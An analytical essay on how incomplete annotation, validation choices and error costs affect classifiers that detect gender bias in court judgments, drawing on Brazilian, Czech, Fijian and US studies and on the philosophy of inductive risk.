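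The result also applies to a classifier that has learned the probabilities well, but a large model trained on little data may just memorise its labels. The Brazilian team's deep fine-tuning reached 100% balanced accuracy on the training data in every experiment. If the annotator missed any biased passages in that data, the classifier learned to label all of them unbiased.

### How missed passages change the scores

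Missed positives also end up in the data that researchers use to score the classifier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 passages are biased and annotators mark a random half of them. The classifier flags 150 passages, of which 120 are biased.

| | Biased and marked | Biased but unmarked | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 30 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 40 | 770 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

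True precision is 120 out of 150, or 80%. But the gold standard contains only 60 of those 120 passages, so the researchers will measure a precision of 40%. Recall doesn't change. The classifier finds 120 of the 200 biased passages and 60 of the 100 marked ones, which is 60% either way. In general, if misses are random:

measured precision = c × true precision

measured recall = true recall

The other scores fall by different amounts:

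| Score | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 40% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes because the 100 missed passages are a small part of the 900 unmarked ones, but precision falls by half because they are a large part of what the classifier flags. A project that reports only balanced accuracy, as the Brazilian one did for its domestic violence cases, could therefore miss half of the biased passages with little effect on the score it reports.

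*Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) warns that missed positives can also make researchers choose the wrong program. In this example, a program that flags nothing has a higher measured accuracy than the classifier (90% against 87%), but its true accuracy is lower (80% against 89%).

Researchers can correct the scores if they know how many biased passages are left among the unmarked ones. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the formulas. The one for false alarms is:

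true false alarm rate = (share of unmarked passages flagged − a × recall) / (1 − a)

Here, a is the share of unmarked passages that are actually biased. In the example, a is 100 out of 900, and the classifier flags 90 of the 900. The formula gives (0.10 − 0.111 × 0.60) / 0.889, or 3.75%, which matches the correct rate of 30 out of 800.

Jain and colleagues also cover the case where some marks are wrong, as the defence lawyers thought a few of the US assistants' marks were. In that case recall needs correcting too, and researchers also need to know what share of the marks are right.

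Few researchers seem to take these problems into account. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviewed 51 papers that proposed methods for this kind of data. Five reported F1 only from data with genuinely unknown labels, and none of them mentioned that the score was an estimate that depended on the misses being random. Only five of the 51 papers reported precision separately, and seven reported recall.

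Saunders and Freitas say the best remedy is to determine the true labels of at least some unlabelled items, such as those the classifier rates most likely to be positive. In the example, a lawyer could reread the 90 passages that the classifier flagged but the annotators left unmarked. She would find that 60 of them are biased, and measured precision would rise to the correct 80%.

Measured recall would then be too high, though. The classifier would have flagged 120 of the 160 known biased passages, giving a recall of 75% instead of the true 60%. To avoid this, the lawyer also has to read a random sample of the passages that neither the classifier nor the annotators flagged. This is tedious, since only about one in 20 would be biased.

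### When annotators miss some kinds of bias more than others

The assumption that annotators miss passages at random is convenient but not very plausible. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) that most data of this kind has selection biases, for instance because the labelled examples are "more obviously positive". A polite insinuation is surely easier to overlook than an insult, although tired annotators may overlook passages more or less at random, and the assistants in the US study did miss some blatant ones.

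Suppose half of the 200 biased passages are blatant and half are subtle, and the annotators mark 90 of the blatant ones but only 10 of the subtle ones. The classifier was trained on labels with similar gaps, so it also tends to miss subtle bias.

| | Biased | Marked | Flagged | Marked and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 110 | 83 |

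The annotators have again marked half of the 200 biased passages, but now measured recall is far too high. The classifier finds 83 of the 100 marked passages but only 27 of the 100 unmarked ones, or 110 of 200 in total, so measured recall is 83% while true recall is 55%. Researchers would overestimate how much gender bias the classifier finds, because it mostly finds the kind that annotators notice.

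The correction for precision fails too. If the classifier also flags 30 unbiased passages, its true precision is 110 out of 140 (79%) and its measured precision is 83 out of 140 (59%). Dividing 59% by c, which is still 0.5, gives an impossible precision of 119%. A less extreme pattern of misses would give a figure below 100%, and the error could go unnoticed.

A classifier trained on incomplete labels may still rank passages correctly, depending on why annotators missed some of the biased ones. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, describes a case in which clearer positives are more likely to be labelled. The classifier's probability estimates are then too low by varying amounts, but it still ranks the items in the right order.

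The classifier can rank passages in the wrong order if annotators overlook one type of bias, however clear it is. The US assistants often missed descriptions of a defendant's lack of remorse, which their guideline didn't list separately. Suppose such a passage has a 90% probability of fitting the theme, and annotators mark one in ten of those that do. The classifier will learn an estimate of 0.09. A doubtful remark about tears, with a 50% probability of fitting and an 80% chance of being marked if it does, will get 0.40 and rank far above it. If annotators never mark a type of passage, the classifier learns that such passages are unbiased, and no adjustment to the scores can recover them.

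Training can correct for uneven misses by giving more weight to the kinds of passage that annotators often miss. *PUe* (2026) builds on this idea, called inverse probability weighting. In the example, each marked blatant passage would count 1/0.9 times and each marked subtle one 1/0.1 times, so each group would again count as 100 passages. But ten subtle passages would stand in for 100, so a mistake in any of them would count ten times.

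The weights also require the 0.9 and the 0.1, which a project seldom knows. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods must either estimate these chances for each item or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for selection bias improved classifiers even when they didn't know how the bias worked. Rereading some of the texts is a more direct option for a legal project.

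If a second lawyer reread 100 random passages from the 900 unmarked ones, she would find about 11 biased ones. The project could then estimate that the annotators had marked between about 40% and 70% of all the biased passages. Rereading 400 would narrow that to roughly 45% to 60%. The lawyer would also see what kinds of bias the annotators had missed, which is probably more useful than the percentage because the project could add those kinds to the guideline. She might miss some of the same kinds herself, though.

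A project that has already read some of its texts twice could also delete some of the marks on purpose and retrain the classifier. Most of the papers that Saunders and Freitas reviewed did something like this, hiding positive examples in the training data and leaving the test data intact. A legal project could train one classifier with a random half of the marks deleted and another with the subtlest half deleted. The difference between the two would show how much it matters which marks are missing.

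### Reading the Brazilian scores

Benatti and colleagues' best balanced accuracy was 88.86% on the domestic violence cases, which they annotated in part, and 95.83% on the parental alienation cases, which they annotated in full. The comparison can't show whether complete labelling caused the seven-point difference, because both classifiers learned only from decisions that the team had read, and the partly labelled collection supplied more of them (160 compared with 49).

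The collections also differ in subject and in how common bias is (18% of the annotated decisions in the first and 26% in the second). Perhaps judges express stereotypes about alienating mothers in more uniform language, which would be easier to learn. To measure the effect of partial labelling, researchers would have to train the same model on all of one labelled collection and on random parts of it, then score every version on the same decisions.

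Each of the two headline figures is also the highest of 160 validation scores. For each collection, the team ran eight experiments of 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and reported the highest score from each. Choosing the highest score favours versions of the model that happened to suit the validation data. A separate test would normally reveal this, but the team's test results weren't statistically significant.

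The validation data was small too. Benatti and colleagues give the parental alienation results as percentages of all validation chunks, and these percentages correspond to whole numbers if there were 38 chunks. For the deep fine-tuning method, at the epoch with the lowest loss, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Not biased | 1 | 13 | 14 |

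These counts give a balanced accuracy of 92.26%. If the classifier had also classified the last unbiased chunk correctly, the score would have been 95.83%, exactly the published best. There are only 14 unbiased chunks, so each error on one lowers the score by 3.6 points. With two such errors instead of none, the score would have been 88.69%, slightly below the best score for domestic violence. Two chunks may therefore account for the apparent advantage of complete labelling.

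The scores may be even less reliable than this suggests. Two other validation scores for the same collection, 87.90% and 94.05%, don't match any whole number of correct answers among 24 biased and 14 unbiased chunks. The team processed the data in batches of 32, so it may have averaged the scores of a batch of 32 and a batch of six. If so, a single chunk in the small batch could have moved the result by much more than 3.6 points.

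The mix of chunks was also unusual. About 63% of the validation chunks were biased, so the classifier had few chances to raise a false alarm, and its precision was 22 out of 23 (96%). If only 18% of the items were biased and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be:

(0.18 × 22/24) / (0.18 × 22/24 + 0.82 × 1/14) = 0.74

About a quarter of the flags would then be wrong. But 18% is the share of decisions that are biased, and most chunks in a biased decision probably contain no bias. If one in ten chunks in each biased decision were biased, only 1.8% of all chunks would be biased, and precision would be about 19%.

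A sample of 14 items with one false alarm is also too small to give a reliable error rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from nearly zero to about 34%. At 34%, precision would be about 37% even if 18% of the items were biased.

### From flagged passages to biased decisions

Benatti and colleagues' rule that one flagged chunk makes a whole decision biased is reasonable as a definition, since one stereotype can taint a judgment. But it multiplies false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags one unbiased chunk in 14 and its errors are independent, the chance that it will flag an entirely unbiased decision of ten chunks is:

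1 − (13/14)^10 = 0.52

The true figure would be lower if errors cluster in certain decisions. It could also be higher, because the team trained and validated the classifier on chunks an expert had judged relevant, and its error rate may be higher on the rest of a decision.

Such errors would greatly distort an estimate of how common bias is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 ten-chunk decisions, of which 180 contain one biased chunk each, the program would flag about 172 of the 180 and about 429 of the unbiased decisions. A researcher who counted the flags would report that 60% of the decisions were biased, when the true figure was 18%.

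If the program required two flagged chunks instead of one, it would flag about 16% of the unbiased decisions, but it would find 46% of the biased ones instead of 96%. Changing the threshold can't make up for a classifier that isn't accurate enough on single chunks. The baseline method wrongly flagged six of the 14 unbiased chunks, so under the original one-chunk rule it would flag nearly every unbiased decision of this length.

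Annotators can avoid the problem by labelling whole decisions themselves. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* took this approach with 272 decisions of two Czech supreme courts. It studied whether the judges were formalistic, meaning they kept closely to the wording of legal rules and gave little weight to purposes or consequences. A formalistic judge would reject an appeal filed one day late even if the lawyer had been in hospital.

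The Czech team marked the types of argument in each paragraph but didn't derive the decision's overall label from them. In pilot studies, some decisions full of formalistic arguments were not formalistic as a whole. One legal principle might settle a case and outweigh many passing references to statutes. A court might also cite a lot of statutory text while criticising a lower court for being too formalistic. Similarly, a judgment that quotes several stereotypes to reject them could contain many suspicious passages without being biased.

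The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on the overall label was 0.65, and they had to discuss any disagreement before a senior expert settled it. Agreement on the types of argument ranged from about 0.20 for practical consequences to 0.95 for case law.

Labelling whole decisions also makes it harder to overlook something. The Czech annotators had to choose "formalistic" or "non-formalistic" for every decision, whereas an annotator who marks passages can leave a page blank without having decided anything about it. The team's paragraph labels have this weakness. The senior expert chose among the labels that the annotators had proposed, so an argument that both annotators missed would presumably have stayed unmarked.

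The best Czech system used one model to pick out the paragraphs that contained arguments, a second to identify the types of argument, and a third to label the decision formalistic or non-formalistic from the pattern of types. The system's balanced F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 83.8%. A single model that labelled decisions directly from their text scored 82.2%. The test set had only 29 decisions, 12 of them non-formalistic, so this difference is too small to show which approach is better.

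But these scores measure errors on whole decisions, which the Brazilian validation scores don't. The three-step system wrongly labelled about 31% of the non-formalistic decisions as formalistic. The Czech researchers warn that a model that predicts a label too often will inflate its frequency in a large collection. This happened in their own test, where the published rates imply that the system labelled about 69% of decisions formalistic, when the true share was 59%. A version without the first step had a slightly lower balanced F1 (83.2%) but put the share at about 61%. That version might be the better choice for studying how common something is in a court's decisions.

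Whole-decision labels give a classifier no information about where the bias is, as the Fijian project showed. The Czech team labelled both whole decisions and passages within them, which took its annotators more than 1,000 hours for about 450 decisions, including those in the pilot studies. For gender bias, a project could label every decision as a whole and mark the biased passages in only some of them, then check how well any rule for combining passage labels reproduces the overall labels.

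### How the 88.86% figure reached a UN Women paper

A policy paper has since repeated the best score for the domestic violence cases without its qualifications. Kraft-Buchman writes in *Gender Bias in Judicial Algorithms*, an expert paper for UN Women, that language models in Brazil detect gender bias in court decisions "with 88.86% accuracy". The figure matches Benatti and colleagues' result to two decimal places, but their result was a balanced accuracy and the highest of many validation scores.

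Most readers would misread the phrase as meaning that the model is right about nearly nine decisions in ten. The score was for selected chunks, and it doesn't show what share of the model's flags are correct. If the classifier were 88.86% accurate on biased and unbiased items alike, and 18% of items were biased, about 36% of its flags would be wrong.

Kraft-Buchman adds that the models revealed systematic patterns in which courts described women as "emotional" and "vindictive" and excused men's violence as provoked. Benatti and colleagues didn't report how often their classifier found such descriptions. Their guideline includes similar phrases as examples of what to mark, but that doesn't show how common they are.

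The UN Women paper's note for this passage cites a dataset for finding names in Brazilian legal texts and an article called *Detecting Gender Bias in Brazilian Court Decisions Using BERT Models*, but not Benatti and colleagues. The article, with Marina Matias Reis as first author, is supposedly on pages 891–915 of the July 2023 issue of the journal *Natural Language Engineering*. It almost certainly doesn't exist. Cambridge University Press' listing, *1024 results in Natural Language Engineering*, shows an article about collecting idioms through a game on pages 909–941 of that issue, which overlap with the cited pages. A web search for the exact title turns up only Benatti and colleagues' paper. Anyone who uses the note to check the 88.86% will therefore not find Benatti and colleagues' study, or their warning that they couldn't assess how well their models would work on new decisions.

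## Which errors are worse, and who bears them

A classifier used on court decisions will wrongly flag some unbiased passages and miss some biased ones. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so someone has to decide which does more harm. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". They disagree about whether researchers should weigh the consequences themselves or leave that to the people who use their results.

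### How sure an annotator needs to be

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that researchers can't avoid weighing how serious different errors would be. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that ethical judgements are part of scientific reasoning itself, as well as part of choosing what to study.

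The same problem comes up before anyone tests a hypothesis, when researchers decide what their data are. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), illustrates this with liver slides from a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats given dioxins. Pathologists evaluated the slides three times, the second for the US Environmental Protection Agency and the third at the paper industry's request, and reported different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in the last group had new classification standards but still couldn't agree, so they voted.

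A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will make dioxins look safer than they are, and the public may suffer from weak regulation. Calling them all cancerous will exaggerate the danger, and industry may pay for rules it didn't need. The pathologist can't tell from the slides which mistake is worse.

An annotator who is unsure about a passage is in much the same position. Suppose a judge sentencing a man for assault remarks that the victim "had returned to the home on several occasions". The annotator thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge is holding this against the victim. If the annotator labels the remark as biased, she may be accusing the judge unfairly. If she leaves it unlabeled, the classifier may learn to treat a probable insinuation as harmless. Benatti and colleagues cite Rudner and Douglas when explaining why their own choices depended on values.

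In Douglas's view, annotators' values can affect how much evidence they ask for, but can't count as evidence. An annotator who marks a remark because she dislikes the judge breaks this rule, and a project can make that less likely by hiding the judge's name. But hiding information doesn't always work. The rats given higher doses had visible liver damage, so the pathologists could recognise their slides, and most of the borderline cases were among them. Similarly, an annotator who doesn't know the judge's name can still see how violent the assault was.

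Labeling doubtful cases consistently in one direction does less harm when researchers only compare groups. If borderline slides are equally common in dosed and undosed rats, and a pathologist treats them all alike, the difference between the groups should be roughly the same whichever way the pathologist labels them. That condition might not hold for ICAAD's comparison of Fijian sentencing decisions before and after it began training judges. Training could teach judges to avoid blunt wording without changing their reasoning, which would make doubtful passages more common. Annotators who leave such passages unmarked would then report a bigger improvement than annotators who mark them.

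### Whether researchers can leave the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. His example is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the claim, the answer will be wrong for one of them, whereas a probability is useful to both.

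A lawyer might use bias labels to choose which judgments to read, and a newspaper might use them to rank judges. A 60% chance that a judgment is biased is enough reason for the lawyer to read it, but far too weak a basis for the newspaper to list the judge by name.

However, a yes-or-no label can't express a 60% chance. Suppose a collection has 100 passages like the one about the victim's return, each with a 60% chance of being biased. Annotators who mark them all will be wrong about 40 of them, and annotators who mark none will miss about 60. A classifier will learn to give such passages a probability near 1 from the first set of labels, or near 0 from the second. Both classifiers report probabilities, as Jeffrey wanted, but the annotators have already made the value judgement, and nobody who uses the classifiers can recover the 60%.

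To follow Jeffrey's advice, a project would have to ask annotators how likely they think each passage is to be biased, or at least let them answer "undecided", as the US defence lawyers could. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who says the probability is 0.6 still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.6. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view had great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without saying how well confirmed they are.

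Rudner's objection seems correct but matters little for annotation. An annotator who writes 0.6 instead of a better 0.7 will change few later decisions, while one who writes "no" instead of "yes" may change many. Recording probabilities therefore reduces the role of value judgement but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't help with defining bias, which itself requires some value judgement.

Researchers can also express uncertainty in words. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended value-free science by pointing to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports how uncertain its findings are. The Brazilian team could likewise say that 12% to 24% of its domestic violence decisions probably contain statements its annotators would mark. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims. Translation was a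 problem for the Brazilian project. A paper for UN Women reported its best validation score for domestic violence cases simply as "88.86% accuracy".

Douglas gives another reason researchers can't leave the whole decision to others. People outside a study can't weigh risks they never hear about, and only the annotators know which passages they were unsure of. Hedging in a final report can work reasonably well, but only if the project has recorded the annotators' doubts from the start.

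### Why two teams preferred different errors

Sexton and Tozzi, who trained classifiers on Fijian court documents, thought that wrongly labelling a document as discriminatory was worse than missing a discriminatory one. They wrote that a label carries some weight, even though it isn't a formal accusation of misconduct, and that a program that assigns one is "potentially impugning the character of a sitting judge". But the lawyers who worked with Wen-Yi and colleagues on US capital trials would rather read irrelevant passages than miss a relevant one.

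The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because whether a false alarm is worse than a miss depends largely on what happens after the program flags something. Sexton and Tozzi recommend precision for a system that runs without much human review, but recall for one that sends documents to experts. The US lawyers were such experts. They spent about a minute and a half on each passage, and no judge or prosecutor faced an accusation because of a flag they rejected.

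### Turning costs into a threshold

Once a team has decided how bad each error is, it can calculate when to flag a passage. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a passage is biased, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If correct labels cost nothing:

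expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not flagging = p × C_FN

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If a miss is four times as bad, it is 0.2. The classifier would flag the remark about the victim's return, at 0.6, with a threshold of 0.2 but not with 0.8. Choosing the usual threshold of 0.5 is also a value judgment, because it assumes the two errors are equally bad.

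The costs can also change which program is best. Sexton and Tozzi's simplest program, NBSVM, and their best version of the language model Longformer had almost the same F1 score (0.77 and 0.78). Their published precision and recall imply the following errors for every 100 discriminatory documents:

| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if false alarms are four times worse | Total cost if misses are four times worse |
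|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBSVM | 34 | 7 | 63 | 143 |
| Longformer | 16 | 33 | 147 | 97 |

NBSVM is much better for a team that worries about false accusations, and Longformer is better for a team that worries about missing biased text. NBSVM's published scores are not quite consistent with each other, so its real error rates may differ, but the example shows that F1 is little help in choosing between the two.

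F1 also weights the two errors unequally. At scores around 0.76, one more miss lowers it about 1.6 times as much as one more false alarm. Sexton and Tozzi's best Longformer setting was the one with the highest F1, although they thought false alarms were worse. Balanced accuracy, which the Brazilian team used, can give more weight to either error, depending on how common bias is in the data. In the team's validation data for parental alienation, biased chunks apparently outnumbered unbiased ones, so each false alarm lowered the score about 1.7 times as much as each miss, a ratio the team probably didn't intend.

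In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) discusses a more general argument that learning algorithms must depend on values because the data alone can't determine what a program should conclude. He thinks some versions of the argument reach this conclusion too quickly, but agrees that putting an algorithm into practice involves value judgements. The threshold depends on values whether or not the general argument holds, because the formula for it includes how bad each kind of error is.

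The formula works only if the program's probabilities are right. If annotators overlooked a random half of the biased passages, for example, a threshold of 0.8 should become 0.4.

A team can also send doubtful passages to a lawyer. Suppose it assigns a loss of 4 to a false alarm, 1 to a miss and 0.2 to a lawyer's review, and that the lawyer is always right. If p is the probability that a passage is biased, review has a lower expected loss than leaving the passage unflagged when p is above 0.2, and a lower expected loss than flagging it without review when p is below 0.95. The lawyer should therefore read everything between 0.2 and 0.95. Without a lawyer, the same team would ignore everything below 0.8. A team that is mainly worried about false alarms can therefore still want high recall when experts check the output.

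### How biased labels can make a classifier look fair

A single threshold doesn't guarantee that errors fall evenly on different groups of people. Researchers often test this by comparing recall, the share of positive cases a classifier finds, between groups. Equal recall across groups satisfies a standard called equal opportunity. The test can give badly wrong results if annotators overlook more bias in one group than in another.

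Suppose a project has city and village cases, with 100 biased passages in each group. The annotators know the city courts better and mark 90 of the biased passages there, but only 50 in the village cases. The classifier finds 90% of the marked passages and none of the others.

| | City cases | Village cases |
|---|---|---|
| Biased passages | 100 | 100 |
| Marked by annotators | 90 | 50 |
| Found by the classifier | 81 | 45 |
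| Measured recall | 90% | 90% |
| True recall | 81% | 45% |

The project would report that its classifier works equally well for women in cities and villages, but the classifier misses 19 biased passages in the city cases and 55 in the village cases. Improving the classifier could make its scores worse. If a new version found 30 of the 50 biased passages that annotators left unmarked in the village cases, its true recall there would rise to 75%, but all 30 would be scored as false alarms.

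Wick and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and fairness do not really conflict. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes how they added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and compared six models on biased and unbiased test data. *ABCFair* (2024) made a similar comparison using school performance data that had both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer methods were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked better in the usual test did worse on the unbiased labels.

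*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models a disadvantaged group that is underrepresented and has random errors in its labels. According to *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023), Blum and Stangl showed that requiring equal opportunity can, under certain conditions, recover the most accurate classifier even from extremely biased data.

The court example helps explain why this can work. Suppose annotators miss biased passages at random, marking 90% of them in city cases and 50% in village cases. A passage with an 80% chance of being biased will get an estimate of 0.72 in a city case and 0.40 in a village case, so a threshold of 0.5 will flag only the first. Because the misses are random, measured recall equals true recall in each group, and the test will show that the classifier finds less of the bias in village cases. To make recall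 equal, the developers can lower the threshold for village cases without knowing which passages the annotators missed.

The misses in the table weren't random. The classifier had learned to miss the same passages as the annotators, so measured recall was already equal and the requirement would have changed nothing. Sharma extends Blum and Stangl's result to any data distribution, as long as the most accurate classifier is itself fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. A legal project would still have to find out how its annotators make mistakes before relying on the extended result.

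Comparing how often the classifier flags passages in each group avoids part of the problem. The comparison doesn't use labels, so, as *How to be fair?* shows, errors in the test labels don't change it. In the example, the classifier correctly flags 81 passages in city cases and 45 in village cases. If both groups had similar numbers of false alarms, the team would notice the gap. But the same gap could appear because city judges use more stereotypes, so someone would have to read the passages to find the cause.

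Other methods try to correct the labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that each item has a true, unbiased label and gives some training examples more weight to recover it. *How to be fair?* found that another weighting method corrected for unrepresentative samples but not for wrong labels. For gender bias in judgments, the assumption that a true label exists is disputed. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) warns that the truth may be unknown or contested, and that researchers often use agreement between annotators as a substitute for it. Agreement wouldn't help with the village cases if every annotator overlooked the same remarks.

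### Who pays for a false alarm or a miss

The threshold formula adds up costs as if one person paid them all, but different people bear the two kinds of error:

| Person | If the program flags an unbiased passage | If the program misses a biased passage |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | May lose reputation, or feel pressure to decide differently | Escapes criticism and may repeat the reasoning |
| Survivor of violence | May pursue a complaint that fails | May never learn that she has grounds for one |
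| Man accused of violence | May lose a reduction in sentence that the law allows | May keep a reduction he shouldn't have received |
| Woman facing a death sentence | Her lawyers may waste time on a weak argument | Her lawyers may overlook an argument that could save her life |

Because judges bear much of the harm from false alarms and survivors bear much of the harm from misses, a court would probably set the threshold higher than a women's rights group would, even if both were honest about the evidence. Neither should choose it alone. A project could ask judges and survivors what ratio of false alarms to misses they think is fair, and publish its results at several thresholds so readers can see how much the choice matters.

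The difference in harm between false alarms and missed passages is greatest in capital cases. US courts have overturned death sentences because of racial stereotyping at trial, and in 2024 a woman on death row was seeking a Supreme Court appeal over gender stereotypes, as Wen-Yi and colleagues note. If the program wrongly flags a passage, her lawyers lose a minute or two, but if it misses one, they may never make the argument. Wen-Yi and colleagues' preference for recall is clearly right for this purpose, but it would be wrong for estimating how often prosecutors use such language, because unchecked false alarms would inflate the figure.

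An error in a published statistic also affects people whose cases weren't in the study. Benatti and colleagues warn that their tools could lead people to overestimate or underestimate bias in Brazilian courts, or to ignore other sources of it. If the estimate is too high, a woman may decide not to report violence because she expects the court to blame her. If it is too low, a government may see no reason to train its judges.

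Even correct labels can harm litigants, because courts don't always remove names properly before they publish judgments full of private details. Benatti and colleagues point out that researchers who share such documents can increase the danger to the people in them, and may be held responsible for it. A dataset that marks the most humiliating remarks in each judgment would make them easier to find.

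### Legal limits on profiling judges

Judges are most at risk when a project publishes results by name, because each judge has few decisions, so chance can strongly affect their results. Suppose 100 judges each write 20 unbiased decisions, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of decisions. If its errors are independent, about four of the judges will have at least five decisions flagged. A newspaper could then wrongly report that these four were biased in at least a quarter of their cases. Judges who hear many rape cases might be flagged even more often, if the classifier often mistakes descriptions of the crime for bias.

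France bans this kind of profiling. A March 2019 justice reform law forbids reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead litigants to choose courts strategically and so disrupt the justice system.

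A French project could presumably still publish the share of all domestic violence appeals that its classifier flagged, since that wouldn't require judges' names. Comparing male and female judges, as the Australian study of parenting cases did, would be riskier if the researchers used names to work out each judge's gender. Even a confidential report to the head of a court might be illegal, because the ban covers evaluating judges as well as publishing the results.

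The ban protects judges from false alarms, but it applies no matter how accurate the classifier is. It also makes it harder to identify a judge who regularly relies on stereotypes, which harms the people who appear before that judge. In countries without such a ban, a project could leave names out of its public data, have lawyers read every flagged passage in full, and then let the judge reply before anyone draws a conclusion about them.
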